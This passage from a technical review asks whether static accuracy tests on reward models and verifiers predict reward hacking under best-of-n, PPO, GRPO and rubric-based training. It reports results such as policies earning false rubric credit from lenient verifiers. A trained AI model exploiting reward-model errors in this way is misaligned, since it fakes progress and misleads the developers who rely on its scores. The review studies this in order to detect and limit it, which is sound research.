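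Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out exactly how much pairwise accuracy can predict in this setting. Let $p$ be the share of a policy's answers to a prompt that are right, and let $A$ be the probability that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. Best-of-2 then returns a right answer with probability

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)A,$$

which gives the 74% in the table when $p=0.5$ and $A=0.98$. For large $n$ the average $A$ no longer matters, because only the highest-scoring answers affect the result. Raise a threshold towards the top of the score range, and compare the share of right answers above it with the share of wrong answers above it. If the ratio of these shares approaches $\kappa$, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches

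$$\frac{\kappa p}{\kappa p + (1-p)}.$$

In the example, only flawed answers have the highest scores, so $\kappa=0$ and accuracy falls towards zero. In that sense, a pairwise test measures how well best-of-2 will work and guarantees nothing about best-of-256. Dorner and colleagues proved that two reward models can perform almost identically up to any chosen $n$ and then reach opposite extremes at larger $n$. They also showed that when answers are either right or wrong, drawing more samples can hurt only if a higher score sometimes means a lower chance of being right.

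Dorner and colleagues tested language models as verifiers of answers to mathematics questions. On one question from GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, several verifiers gave nearly the same best-of-n accuracy up to $n=3$ and then diverged. Over the whole test set, a 4-billion-parameter verifier matched a 32-billion-parameter one when there were few samples, but a gap opened as the number grew. These results are about sampling, but the paper also proves a link to reinforcement learning. With a pass-or-fail reward, as the KL penalty shrinks to zero, the best policy approaches the result of drawing answers until one passes.

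How fast can selection multiply an error? Best-of-n can make an answer at most $n$ times as probable as it was. A flaw in 1% of samples can therefore appear in at most 16% of best-of-16 results, and the example comes close to this limit with 15%. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, used this fact to bound the damage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average disagreement between the reward model and the true reward over which of two answers from the original policy is better, with a disagreement about a tie counting one half. They measured quality by win rate, meaning how often the selected answer beats a fresh one from the original policy. Compared with any target policy, best-of-n loses at most about

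$$n\,\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

in win rate, up to a constant factor, plus a term for the difficulty of finding answers as good as the target policy's among $n$ samples. That second cost falls as $n$ grows, while the cost of the reward model's errors rises. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, had already proved that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking when $n$ is large.

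The bound partly supports the forecast, since a lower pairwise error allows a larger $n$ at the same risk. But $\varepsilon$ is the error on pairs of the policy's own answers, which a set of hand-edited minimal pairs doesn't measure. The bound also describes the worst case, so two reward models with the same $\varepsilon$ may behave very differently.

Developers can limit the multiplication without improving the reward model. Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random among the top $1/M$ of the samples, which caps the multiplication at about $M$ however many samples there are. In the example, choosing at random from the top tenth of 256 samples would return a flawed answer about 10% of the time, compared with 92% for ordinary best-of-256. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that, on coding tasks, it is best for almost all models not to sample at all if a wrong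 program does ten times as much harm as a right one does good.

### Two forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this happens. Two of them, the regressional and the extremal, need only selection for high scores, and they differ in how well a test on pairs can predict them. (The others are causal, where an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, and adversarial, where another agent games the measure.)

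Regressional Goodhart arises when the proxy equals the goal plus noise. Anyone who selects for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise, so the chosen answers are worse than their scores suggest. If the goal and the noise are independent and both follow normal distributions with variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_Z^2$, the share of a proxy gain that is real is, on average,

$$q = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_Z^2}.$$

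If the noise has half the standard deviation of the goal, for example, 80% of the gain in the proxy is real. That share is the same at every level of the proxy, so this kind of noise makes optimisation less efficient but never makes the average gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues saw it fall and concluded that something besides this simple noise was involved.

If regressional Goodhart were the whole problem, pairwise accuracy would be an excellent forecast. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, calculated the relation between accuracy and $q$ under these assumptions and found it close to a straight line. Their integral simplifies to

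$$q = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(A-\tfrac12)\big),$$

where $A$ is accuracy on random pairs. An accuracy of 70% means that about 35% of the proxy gain is real, 75% means half, and 80% means about 65%. The measured results didn't follow the line so neatly. For proxies with accuracies of roughly 70% to 80%, Wen and colleagues found almost no fall in gold reward when one reward model served as the gold standard, and a clear fall for nearly every proxy when another did.

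One possible reason is that the noise isn't normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and noise under different distributions. Normal noise has only a weak effect. If the noise has a heavier power-law tail than the goal, so that very large errors are more common than very good answers, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring cases. A static test would seldom sample those cases. The 1% flaw above is a crude version of such a tail.

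Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces answers unlike those on which the link between proxy and goal was observed. The reward model may have learned too simple a rule, or the true relation may change outside the familiar range. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may continue to reward length beyond the point where it helps. They believe that extremal Goodhart causes most of the decline that $\beta$ measures in their gold reward curves. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as a problem that arises only when optimisation is strong enough to leave the range of typical outputs. Most test pairs consist of typical outputs, so a test can measure the noise among them well and still not predict an extremal failure.

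### Coverage and reachability

A static test can detect an error only if one of its pairs contains that kind of error. This is the problem of coverage. (Huang and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the probability that the policy gives to good answers.) Minimal pairs cover small changes to the answers that someone chose to edit. They might include a thousand wrong dates and names but no answer that claims an expert has checked it. If the reward model gives such claims extra points, it could get every pair right and still be easy to exploit. More pairs of the same kind would make the measured accuracy more precise but wouldn't reveal this error.

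The opposite problem is that a test full of errors the policy never makes may rank reward models wrongly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared accuracy on a policy's own answers with accuracy on answers from elsewhere. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs from the policy and pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the gold scores while keeping the order of the answers.

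| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy pairs | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% policy pairs | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% policy pairs | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% policy pairs | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% policy pairs | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Compressed gold reward | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| Gold reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

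Ranking the five trained models by accuracy on UltraFeedback answers gives nearly the opposite order to ranking them by accuracy on the policy's answers. The best model on the UltraFeedback answers is the worst on the policy's. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with this pattern of accuracy trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. They used ordinary pairs rather than minimal ones, but the same risk applies to any test whose wrong answers come from an editor or another model.

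Reachability also depends on how much the developer samples. If a policy produces a flaw once in a million answers, a single best-of-256 draw has about a 0.03% chance of including it. A reinforcement-learning run that generates ten million answers would produce it about ten times, and could make it more common each time. Forecasting therefore requires both the policy's rate of producing a flaw and the reward model's rate of accepting it. The product of the two is the exposure that audits before training are meant to measure.

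### The size of score differences

Accuracy depends only on which answer in each pair scores higher. Suppose a reward model gets 99 minimal pairs right by 0.01 points each and one wrong by 3 points. Its accuracy is 99%, but the wrong answers score about 0.02 points higher on average, so a policy that gave every wrong answer would receive more reward than one that gave every right answer. Methods such as PPO respond to the size of the scores, so a single large error can outweigh many pairs ranked correctly by small margins.

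Even a reward model that makes no ranking errors can be a poor guide if its scores are too close together. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random answers:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

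The paper's main theorem concerns policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO. Let $V$ be the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start of training. The time until the gold reward rises by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. When all probable answers have nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero because changing the policy makes little difference to the reward. The proof also shows that the gradient can only grow slowly from there.

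A policy can therefore learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model, because the model can rank every answer correctly but give the probable ones nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues also construct an almost completely inaccurate reward model from which a policy learns fast, because it scores one good answer much higher than all others. In another theorem, two reward models each reward a different good answer, and which one works better for training depends on which answer the initial policy can produce. These last two results assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for every possible answer. All the theorems assume exact gradients, which real training only estimates from samples.

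The experiments with Pythia-2.8B agreed with the theory. Training on the compressed gold reward, despite its perfect accuracy, raised gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation isn't good evidence that accuracy does harm, because the correlations cover only about half a dozen reward models, including the compressed model, which by design has perfect accuracy and the lowest variance.

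These results are about the speed of improvement, not exploitability. Razin and colleagues note that more accurate reward models are usually less prone to hacking. In their longer runs, gold reward levelled off sooner for policies trained on learned proxies than for policies trained on the gold reward itself, and with the proxies it sometimes fell. High variance helps a policy learn faster to produce whatever the reward model rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. In a second experiment, they trained several policies with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and gold reward didn't rise to match.

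The optimisation method determines how much the size of the score differences matters. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so compressing them doesn't change which answer it picks, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which cancels uniform compression but not uneven compression. It can therefore still push a policy towards a long wrong answer when the reward model gets the minimal pair right, as with the cat answers.

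## How well does ordinary preference accuracy predict what optimisation does?

A developer choosing among several reward models would like to avoid training a policy with each one. A static test helps if the reward models that score higher on it also produce better policies. Researchers often measure this agreement with a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and ranges from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). Minimal pairs are worth building for this purpose only if accuracy on them predicts policy quality better than accuracy on ordinary pairs does, so the results for ordinary pairs are the baseline.

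Most of the studies measure the policy's final quality rather than exploitation. A policy may do badly because it exploits the reward model or because, as Razin and colleagues showed, it learns from the reward model too slowly.

### Reward models with a known amount of noise

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 105,000 public preference pairs. To vary the models' quality, they swapped the labels on a different share of the pairs for each one. Each model served in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations.

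The researchers optimised a policy against every reward model, once with best-of-n at $n=1{,}280$ and once with PPO without a KL penalty. To measure a proxy's accuracy, they counted how often it agreed with the gold model on the answer pairs in RewardBench, a public test set that mixes ordinary chat comparisons with harder pairs, such as correct and buggy programs. For the outcome they calculated

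$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, and the other two policies come from optimising against the proxy and against the gold model with the same settings. The paper uses this ratio as its measure of regret, although a higher value means a better policy. At 1, optimising the proxy gained as much as optimising the gold reward itself. At 0 it gained nothing, and below 0 it did harm.

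The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. The Kendall correlations, which are based on how many pairs are in the right order, were 0.66 and 0.47. This means the more accurate of two proxies gave the better policy about 83% of the time for best-of-n and 73% for PPO, compared with 50% by chance. Wen and colleagues call the correlation weak and stress that proxies of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

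Random label swaps are a favourable case for accuracy, because they probably damage a reward model fairly evenly instead of teaching it one particular mistake. A further best-of-n experiment used reward models trained on different amounts of the training data. The correlation was much lower than among reward models that ranged in size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues suggest that the models trained on different amounts of data were too similar to one another. If so, accuracy may be least helpful when a developer is choosing between reward models of nearly equal quality.

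A moderate KL penalty made PPO more predictable. In a separate comparison of penalties, the Spearman correlation was 0.48 with no penalty and 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05. But the correlation with no penalty was 0.61 in the main experiment, so these estimates can differ by more than 0.1 in the same setting.

### Which answers and prompts make the better test

Wen and colleagues found that a test did not consistently predict better when its answers came from the policy that the developer plans to optimise. With the policy's own answers, the correlation was 0.64 for best-of-n and 0.65 for PPO, compared with 0.75 and 0.61 with RewardBench's original answers. Razin and colleagues found that the source of the answers did matter, probably because they had trained their reward models on different sources, so each model was strong on answers from its own source. Reward models that differ only in random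 label noise have no such strengths on particular sources.

The quality of the test answers mattered more. For best-of-n, the most predictive pairs contained a middling answer and a poor one. For PPO, they contained a very good answer and a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further, to a point where most of its answers are good. A minimal pair made by planting an error in a good answer would also test the upper part of the quality range, but this experiment didn't include such pairs.

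The choice of test prompts also mattered, especially for best-of-n. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts. For PPO, even accuracy on mathematics prompts hardly predicted results on mathematics (0.15). Rewording the test prompts had little effect on how well accuracy predicted best-of-n results, but gradually made it a worse predictor of PPO results.

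Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench's "Chat Hard" prompts, some of which come from LLMBar, predicted the results on ordinary chat prompts better than accuracy on those ordinary prompts did (0.68 against 0.53 for best-of-n, and 0.50 against 0.35 for PPO). They sampled new answers for this comparison instead of using LLMBar's near-miss answers, so the result doesn't show whether those answers make a better test.

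Comparing five answers per prompt instead of two slightly raised the correlation, from about 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.67 under both methods. Calibration, which measures whether the size of a score difference matches the chance of being right, was almost unrelated to the outcome.

### Human votes as the gold measure

Those experiments used a reward model in place of human judges. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human judges in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They selected nine popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. The top-ranked answer became the chosen answer, and one from a random position in the ranking became the rejected answer.

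The researchers then trained a separate policy on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones without using a reward model during training. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on these policies and a few unmodified models.

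The resulting scores ran from 1172 to 1216, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The original Llama model scored 1178. Four of the nine reward models therefore produced policies that people liked no better than the original, even though all nine had done well on a static test.

Frick and colleagues compared the votes with many static measures, which together form a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. The best predictor was accuracy on 16,038 pairs that Chatbot Arena visitors had judged earlier. Its correlation with the votes was 0.77, and 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to the categories of prompt on which each reward model did worst. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. Measures of whether a reward model ranked 20 language models in the right order had almost no correlation with the votes, perhaps because a reward model can get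 the averages right while misjudging many individual answers.

Accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones, on questions with checkable solutions, predicted the votes less well. InternLM2-20B-Reward was right on 63% of these pairs and InternLM2-7B-Reward on 60%, but the smaller model produced the better policy, scoring 1204 against 1173. On programming problems the smaller model did worse than chance, at 44%. Visitors' votes depend on more than correctness, so a test of correctness may predict something other than what the votes measure.

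Frick and colleagues also object that planted errors are unrealistic. They found that scores on RewardBench, which includes some constructed pairs, correlated negatively with the votes across these nine models. That correlation is weak evidence against minimal pairs, because RewardBench contains many other kinds of pairs and the nine models were chosen for their high scores, which leaves little variation for measuring a correlation.

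The positive result is also uncertain. With nine reward models, a 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers chose the best predictors after trying many. The setup also favoured a strong correlation, because the preference pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. DPO on one fixed batch of answers gives a policy little opportunity to search for the reward model's errors. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may cause more overoptimisation and may benefit from different qualities in a reward model.

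### Lists of answers and personal preferences

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer lists of answers predict the effects of optimisation better than pairs do. Its test set contains over 18,000 pairs, built from real users' prompts, answers by 14 language models and quality scores from GPT-4. It also contains lists with one winner and at least two losers, where a reward model succeeds only if it scores the winner above every loser. One overrated loser makes the model fail, just as one overrated sample can decide the result of best-of-n.

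Zhou and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of five answers to prompts from other benchmarks, then compared the models' ranking by the quality of their picks with their ranking on the test set. The two rankings agreed to some extent, and accuracy on lists generally predicted the results better than accuracy on pairs. RewardBench again predicted them poorly. Best-of-5 is mild optimisation, at most about 0.8 nats, so the study shows which reward models choose well among a few answers, not which would hold up under stronger optimisation. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning, which they considered too slow and unstable.

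Among the top ten reward models, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57. Models that ranked higher on one tended to rank lower on the other, so an overall average can hide a model's weakness on one of them.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, made pairs that are closer to matched pairs. For each of 2,830 questions, Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that met the user's particular wishes and one written to ignore them. Human annotators gave both kinds of answer average scores of at least 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. For meeting the user's wishes, the first kind averaged about 4.9 and the second about 1.5.

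The researchers then used six reward models to optimise Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small policy, with best-of-16 and with PPO. A larger language model judged how well the responses met each user's wishes. Before optimisation, the policy scored 0.136 on this measure.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the pairs | Score after best-of-16 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
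| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The least accurate reward model, little better than chance, produced the second-best policy under both best-of-16 and PPO. All six reward models improved on the initial policy with best-of-16, but two made it worse with PPO. A reward model that is safe for selecting answers may therefore be unsafe to train on.

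The Spearman correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Ma and colleagues emphasise that these exceed the correlations of 0.03 to 0.14 for two other sets of personal preferences. But with only six reward models, a random ranking would reach 0.37 about one time in four, and removing InternLM2-1.8B would raise the PPO correlation to 0.9. The paper's confidence intervals for each model's accuracy are narrow, but they don't account for the uncertainty from having so few models.

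### Better verifiers in training on rubrics

The evidence is more direct for language-model judges, because one study measured exploitation throughout training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained policies to answer medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric of weighted criteria. A verifier decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was those criteria's share of the total weight.

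The researchers compared two verifiers, GPT-4o-mini and the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B, and kept all other settings the same. Three stronger models from different companies served as a reference panel. Before training, they measured how often each verifier agreed with the panel's majority on answers from the initial policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Every 25 steps during training, they examined the criteria for which the policy had just begun to get credit. Their exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. After training, judges who did not see the rubric compared the overall quality of the trained and initial policies on a seven-point scale.

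| Verifier and subject | Agreement before training | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training | Change in overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% | −2.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% | −1.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
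| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

The verifier with higher agreement was exploited much less, but the policy trained against it still found errors to exploit. Before training, this verifier wrongly credited about 5% of all criteria, while about 15% to 28% of the credits the policy newly earned were wrong. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because only the first has a denominator that includes criteria that earned no credit. Still, a developer who saw 92% agreement would probably not expect about a fifth of the policy's apparent progress to be false.

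The two verifiers made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated an implied claim as stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the required claim. A minimal pair could test for each one, for example by removing one of two required facts from an answer.

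On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weaker verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the better verifier was still improving at the end. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, and judges who saw no rubric preferred the initial policy to the medical policy trained with the better verifier on 78.4% of prompts. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8%. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and little penalised errors or padding.

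This part of the loss came from the rubric and would remain even if the verifier applied every criterion perfectly. It may also explain why the weaker verifier's medical policy lost more quality than its science policy despite a lower exploitation rate. Testing a verifier on individual criteria, whether with ordinary answers or minimal pairs, would not reveal what the rubric leaves out.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination only once, and their two verifiers were too far apart in agreement to show whether a difference of two or three points would matter. However, they found a warning sign that doesn't require a stronger judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was hidden. This gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores stopped rising, so a developer could use it to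 decide when to end training.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that a policy can tolerate a surprisingly noisy reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on 374 short programming problems, each with three unit tests. In the main experiment, each time a prompt came up, there was a fixed probability that they would reverse every test result for the whole group of answers to it.

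Without noise, training raised the average score on 90 other problems from 0.49 to 0.89. At noise rates up to 20%, the final score stayed within one percentage point of that on average, and at 30% within about two points. At 40% and above, it dropped substantially. Each rate had only a few runs, so the confidence interval at 20% is wide, ranging from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The mathematics of GRPO explains the tolerance. Reversing all the results in a group turns each answer's advantage $A$ into $-A$. If this happens with probability $p$, the expected advantage is

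$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

If noise reverses 20% of verdicts, the average policy gradient keeps its direction but is 60% as strong. At 50%, it is zero. This calculation ignores PPO-style clipping, which GRPO also uses. According to Plesner and colleagues, *Rate or Fate?* predicts that noise that reverses each verdict independently mainly affects how fast the policy learns, as long as the verdicts remain informative.

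*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports a very different result for systematic errors, which a verifier repeats whenever the same pattern appears. Depending on the pattern, learning only slowed, stopped early or collapsed, even on a relatively simple task. Neither the overall error rate nor Youden's $J$ (the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted) predicted the outcome well.

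Both findings can hold because random errors average out, unlike systematic ones. Suppose half of a policy's initial answers are right. Three invented verifiers each misjudge 10% of the policy's initial answers and have $J=0.8$. The last column shows the best policy under each verifier as the KL penalty shrinks to zero, using a result Dorner and colleagues proved for pass-or-fail rewards.

| Verifier's errors | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers after optimisation |
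|---|---|---|---|
| Random, drawn afresh each time | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Always accepts one kind of wrong answer | 100% | 20% | 83% |
| Always rejects one kind of right answer | 80% | 0% | 100% |

With random errors, a right answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so the policy earns the most reward when it is always right. If a verifier always accepts one kind of wrong answer, that kind earns as much as a right answer, so optimisation doesn't steer the policy away from it. If only 5% of the initial answers were right, $J$ would still be 0.8, but only 21% of the optimised policy's answers would be right. Always rejecting one kind of right answer does no lasting harm if the policy can find another kind, but it could halt progress on problems where the policy can't find one. If a verifier rejected all the right answers that the policy could find and accepted one kind of wrong answer,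 optimisation would drive accuracy towards zero.

The error patterns in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* were also artificial, since the researchers specified them by hand. Errors in real verifiers are probably somewhere between purely random and purely systematic, though the recurring mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues found are closer to systematic. Plesner and colleagues note that their random noise doesn't represent persistent blind spots. When they replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted the test results, the policy's best score was 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.70 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.90 for real tests. The two verifiers differ in how often they err and which errors they make, so this comparison can't show how much each difference contributed to the drop in score.

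## Do closely matched pairs predict exploitation better?

Liu and colleagues compared RM-Bench scores with the performance of trained policies, using four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 family of open language models. Each reward model was trained on 60,000 pairs from a different preference data set and then supplied the reward for a PPO run with the same settings. All four scored poorly on RM-Bench, with overall accuracies between 52.2% and 60.1%.

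One of their comparisons comes close to measuring exploitation. Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic benchmark for chat models, can score a policy with or without a correction for length and Markdown. If the correction lowers the score sharply, much of the policy's apparent quality came from style. The correction lowered policies' scores less when their reward model had higher hard accuracy in RM-Bench's chat domain. This suggests that a reward model less influenced by style produces a policy that relies less on style, but the trend has only four points, and the hard comparisons contain no minimal pairs.

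The better-known comparison is with policy performance. For mathematics, code and safety, Liu and colleagues compared reward models' accuracy on RM-Bench with how much the policy's scores on other benchmarks changed from those of the model it started from. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. The p-values fit a calculation with twelve points, one for each reward model in each domain. These points aren't independent, because the same four reward models appear in all three domains. Even if they were, the 95% confidence intervals would run from −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. With one point per reward model, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, on the grounds that policies tend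 to write code in a uniform style. Still, being free to choose the measure makes it easier to find a correlation.

### RewardMATH

The mathematics pairs in RewardBench are extremely mismatched. In each pair, a person wrote the right solution and a version of GPT-4 without training on human feedback wrote the wrong one. People skip steps that language models spell out, so a reward model can tell the two apart without checking the mathematics. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, replaced these pairs with RewardMATH, which has one right solution for each problem, rewritten by GPT-4 in its own steps, and nine wrong ones from various models. A reward model succeeds only if it scores the right solution above all nine, which would happen one time in ten by chance.

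*AceMath* (2024), which describes a family of mathematics models and used both tests, reports accuracy above 95% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs but only about 30% or less for most reward models on RewardMATH. The ranking also differed between the tests. An OpenAssistant reward model with 1.4 billion parameters was among the best on RewardBench's pairs, but on RewardMATH it scored below Beaver-7B, which had come last on RewardBench. Most language models acting as judges scored close to zero because they gave right and wrong solutions the same mark.

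RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the results of optimised policies, while RewardBench scores hardly correlated with them. In best-of-n experiments, gold reward collapsed less as $n$ grew for reward models that scored higher on RewardMATH, while the OpenAssistant model overoptimised quickly. But RewardMATH both removes the mismatch in form found in RewardBench's pairs and adds eight more wrong solutions per problem, so we can't tell from this comparison alone which change improved the prediction.

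### Measuring the degree of overoptimisation

Six of the seven researchers took up that question in a larger study. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 ways of building a test. They needed one number for how badly each reward model holds up under optimisation, and they defined it from the best-of-n curves of Gao and colleagues. With $x=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, they fitted a curve $f(x)$ for the trusted reward and a curve $g(x)$ for the reward model under test, both of the form $x(\alpha-\beta x)$. The degree of overoptimisation is

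$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

where $k$ is the largest distance measured. The trusted reward was either another reward model or, in the "oracle" version, simply whether the final answer was correct. The oracle version is the more informative one, because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

The published values make most sense if the curves $f$ and $g$ both show the trusted reward of the selected answers, where the trusted measure selects the answers for $f$ and the reward model selects them for $g$. A $\gamma$ of 0 then means the reward model selects as well as the trusted measure, and a $\gamma$ of 1 means it does no better than picking at random. A value above 1 would mean that selecting with the reward model does harm overall.

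The researchers computed $\gamma$ for 14 public reward models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, using up to 1,024 answers to each. Nine of the models give each answer a single score. The other five are process reward models, which score each step, and the researchers combined the step scores with a geometric mean. The main policy was MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. On its answers, oracle $\gamma$ ranged from 0.416 for a Skywork process reward model to 0.994 for the OpenAssistant model. Best-of-64 accuracy was 56.2% with the Skywork model and 26.2% with the OpenAssistant model.

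Across the 14 reward models, oracle $\gamma$ has a correlation of −0.99 with best-of-64 accuracy on the same problems, so it measures almost the same thing as how well best-of-n works. A reward model with random scores would have a $\gamma$ of about 1, and so would one whose selected answers improve at first and then get worse until the gain is gone. Only the second shows the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found. A test that predicts $\gamma$ therefore predicts how much of the possible gain a developer will miss, whatever the cause.

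Measuring $\gamma$ takes over 500,000 scored answers per reward model, which is why a cheap static test would be useful.

### Removing gross differences

All 16 tests used MATH500 problems, but the right and wrong answers came from different sources. Kim and colleagues measured how well each test predicted $\gamma$ with $r^2$, the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in $\gamma$ that the test scores account for. Four of the tests compare one right answer with one wrong answer and differ only in who wrote them. These are the results for oracle $\gamma$ and the MetaMATH policy:

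| Right answer | Wrong answer from GPT-4 without human-feedback training | Wrong answer from a mix of models |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The top left cell is RewardBench's design. Changing only the right answers or only the wrong ones helps a little, but changing both raises $r^2$ from 0.03 to 0.82, as expected if the benefit comes from making right and wrong answers alike. A machine-written right answer still looks different from the untuned GPT-4's output, and a human-written one looks different from any model's.

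RewardBench's math pairs set a correct human solution against an incorrect machine-written one, and the two tend to differ in length as well as correctness. For example, one problem asks for the smallest $k$ that makes $240k$ a perfect cube. The human solution factors 240 and gives the correct answer, 900, in two lines, while GPT-4's takes eight steps, loses a factor of 2 and arrives at 225. Across the whole set, the human solutions average 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model that prefers short answers would do very well. The OpenAssistant model got 95.1% of the pairs right, but its accuracy dropped to 20.2% when GPT-4o rewrote the right answers and the wrong ones stayed the same.

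The mismatch also gave good reward models low scores. ArmoRM, a reward model that combines several objectives, scored highest on RewardBench's design with 98.7%, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 66.4%. But in best-of-64, the Qwen model reached 52.8% accuracy and ArmoRM reached 37.8%. The Qwen model scored highest on the pairs in the bottom right cell.

### Adding variety

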